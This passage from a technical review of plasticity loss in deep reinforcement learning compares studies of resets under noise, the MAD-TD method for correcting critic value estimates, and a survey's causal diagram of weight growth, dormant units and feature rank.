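As predicted, the advantage of resets over plain SAC grew as observation noise increased. Resets still helped with action noise, but their advantage did not grow, contrary to the prediction. Observation noise also hides part of the robot's true state, so it changes the agent's problem as well as making the data noisier.

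Bordne and Biedenkapp's scoring method may account for some of the growth in the relative advantage of resets. They placed each score on a scale from a random agent's result to the best method's result at the same noise level. If a random agent scores 10 and the best method 810, a gap of 80 points between two methods is 10% of the range. If noise lowers the best score to 210, the same gap is 40%. They chose this scale because they consider a fixed gap more important when the task is harder, but on it the relative advantage of resets can grow even if their advantage in points does not.

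Their plasticity probe also gave mixed results. On the running quadruped and, less clearly, the walking humanoid, more noise produced more agents with low plasticity, and those agents tended to score lower. Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that noise and plasticity loss reinforce each other on hard tasks. But plasticity and scores are only correlated, and an agent that fails for another reason might lose plasticity as a result. On the easier task of making a two-legged walker run, noise made the agents more plastic on average, and plasticity was weakly associated with lower scores.

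Plasticity fell most at the start of training. In agents with periodic resets, it fell again after each reset, but by less each time. Both the primacy bias and value divergence predict this pattern, so the timing alone can't distinguish between them. The buffer is larger at each reset, which makes it harder to overfit (the primacy bias) and means it covers more of the actions the policy might take (value divergence).

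Adding layer normalisation to resets lowered scores under observation noise, whereas Nauman and colleagues found that the pair was among the best combinations on the Control Suite. The noise could explain the difference, but so could the training settings, since they saw the pair's strongest results at 16 updates per step and normalised only the critic.

Value divergence ruined plain SAC in the hardest setting, the quadruped with strong observation noise. Bordne and Biedenkapp distinguish this sudden failure from the gradual decline that plasticity loss and early overfitting tend to cause. Resets repair both, so we can't tell from their growing advantage under noise which problem the noise made worse.

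### Correcting the values first

Voelcker and colleagues suspected that high replay ratios fail mainly because the critic has wrong values for actions that the current policy would take but the agent has never tried. They tried to stabilise the critic's values and then checked whether resets still helped.

The researchers first measured the critic's error in an agent learning to make the simulated dog walk. The agent used TD3 and already had clipped double Q-learning and an architecture that prevents extreme divergence. They kept about 5% of its transitions out of training. The critic's error was higher on these held-out transitions than on the training data, which is ordinary overfitting. They then put the simulator back into the held-out states, let the current policy choose the action, and recorded what happened. The critic's error on these new transitions was higher still. Overfitting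 cannot explain this second gap, which came from the difference in actions, because the critic had trained on neither set.

Their mathematical analysis shows why this matters. Consider a critic that multiplies fixed features by trainable weights. Let $D$ contain the frequencies of states and actions in data from an old policy, $P$ the probabilities of moving to each next state, and $\Pi_{\text{old}}$ and $\Pi$ the old and current policies. The stability of the weights depends on the matrix

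$$D(I-\gamma P\Pi) = D(I-\gamma P\Pi_{\text{old}}) + \gamma D P(\Pi_{\text{old}}-\Pi).$$

The first term on the right always reduces errors. The second is zero if the policy has not changed. Otherwise it can increase errors, and if it outweighs the first term, the values diverge.

The remedy, MAD-TD, trains a second network to predict the reward and next state that follow an action. It replaces 5% of the transitions in every batch with predicted ones that start from a stored state but use the current policy's action. Both the early overestimation and the extra error on the policy's own actions disappeared. On the dog tasks, returns improved or stayed level as the number of updates per step increased. Without the predicted transitions, the same agent stagnated or got worse.

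It is surprising that so little data was enough. In the earlier example of a diverging critic with a single weight, the agent would have to draw about a fifth of every batch from the second state to stop the divergence. Real critics presumably generalise to untried actions well enough to be much closer to stable.

Resets barely improved MAD-TD, even on the hardest tasks, whereas BRO, an earlier agent for high replay ratios, could not perform reliably without resets. Voelcker and colleagues found no strong evidence of a primacy bias or plasticity loss on the Control Suite once they had corrected the value estimates, and they attribute the few gains from resets to renewed exploration.

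This is good evidence that wrong value estimates explain much of the failure at high replay ratios on these tasks. It is weaker evidence against plasticity loss as a cause, because the agent had a classification loss and features of limited size, which help preserve plasticity. The small benefit from resets is also an indirect measure of plasticity, and a probe with new targets might still have found some decline.

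Voelcker and colleagues warn against generalising from their results. The Control Suite gives frequent rewards and exact measurements of the robot's joints, while many studies of plasticity loss use Atari games, where the agent learns from images and may see few rewards. Their agent also kept all its experience, so it never had to learn from a buffer that had discarded old data.

### The survey's causal diagram

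Klein and colleagues diagram the possible causes of plasticity loss in value-based agents. In their diagram, targets with a large average and the non-stationarity of RL together produce large, unstable gradients, which make the weights grow. Larger weights sharpen the loss landscape and cause other faults, and the agent's performance falls. Klein and colleagues call these connections plausible and say the field has found many correlations but has rarely established causation.

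The start of the causal chain has the best support, because large average targets and abrupt label changes each do harm on their own. But they may not do this harm by producing large gradients. Targets with a wide range also produce large errors and gradients, yet they did no harm in the regression experiments of Lyle and colleagues. A large average seems to damage the features more directly, through the shared direction that stores the average.

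It is less certain that large gradients make the weights grow when an agent uses Adam, because the size of Adam's updates depends much more on sudden jumps in the gradient than on its lasting size. For these agents, unstable gradients are therefore a more likely cause of weight growth than consistently large ones.

The next step in the causal chain, in which larger weights make the loss sharper, applies to networks without normalisation. In normalised networks, larger weights instead make the loss flatter and shrink the effective learning rate. In the Atari agents of Lyle and colleagues, the weights may not have grown enough for either effect to matter.

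One connection follows from the mathematics. Suppose that every unit in a network without bias terms has become linear or dead. The gradient of its output with respect to the weights of layer $k$ is then a fixed matrix $A_k$ times the input $x$, so the neural tangent kernel is

$$K(x,x') = x^\top \Big(\sum_k A_k^\top A_k\Big)\, x' .$$

If a network's units are all linear, the rank of its kernel can't exceed the number of input values. For example, if a robot's state consists of 24 numbers, a small update can change the predictions for a batch of 256 states in at most 24 independent ways. Linear units therefore cause a low-rank kernel. But a kernel can lose rank in other ways, so a low-rank kernel doesn't show that the units are linear.

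Researchers don't know the direction of the link between dormant units and falling feature rank. Dormant units limit the rank directly. If 400 of the 512 units in a layer always output zero, the rank of its features is at most 112, and ReDo does raise the rank when it revives units. But low rank could also make units dormant. When the features of all inputs are nearly parallel, an update that lowers the weighted sum of a unit in the next layer for one input lowers it for all of them, which can make the unit dormant. Klein and colleagues leave open whether rank collapse and dormant units cause plasticity loss or only accompany it.

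Standard measurements won't separate the causes. *Plasticine* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides code for more than 13 remedies and six metrics, so that researchers can compare them on the same agents. The metrics are the share of dormant units, the share of active units, two versions of feature rank, the change in the weights and the size of the gradients. All six measure symptoms, and none measures how quickly the network can fit new targets. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not yet settled how to measure plasticity.

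The causal relation between plasticity loss and overestimation is the hardest to reduce to one direction. Klein and colleagues say that plasticity loss contributes to overestimation, while Bordne and Biedenkapp treat diverging values as a cause of severe plasticity loss. The evidence that diverging values cause plasticity loss is stronger, because regression on large targets damages a network's plasticity even without reinforcement learning.

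The survey also describes a feedback loop in agents with a replay buffer. The agent picks untried actions whose values are too high, which leads to large errors and gradients. The weights then grow, and the values rise further. The order of events may differ between runs, and a remedy can work by breaking the loop at any point. Voelcker and colleagues corrected the values of untried actions, while Hussing and colleagues limited the size of the features. Both methods stabilised the critic, though they acted on different parts of the loop.
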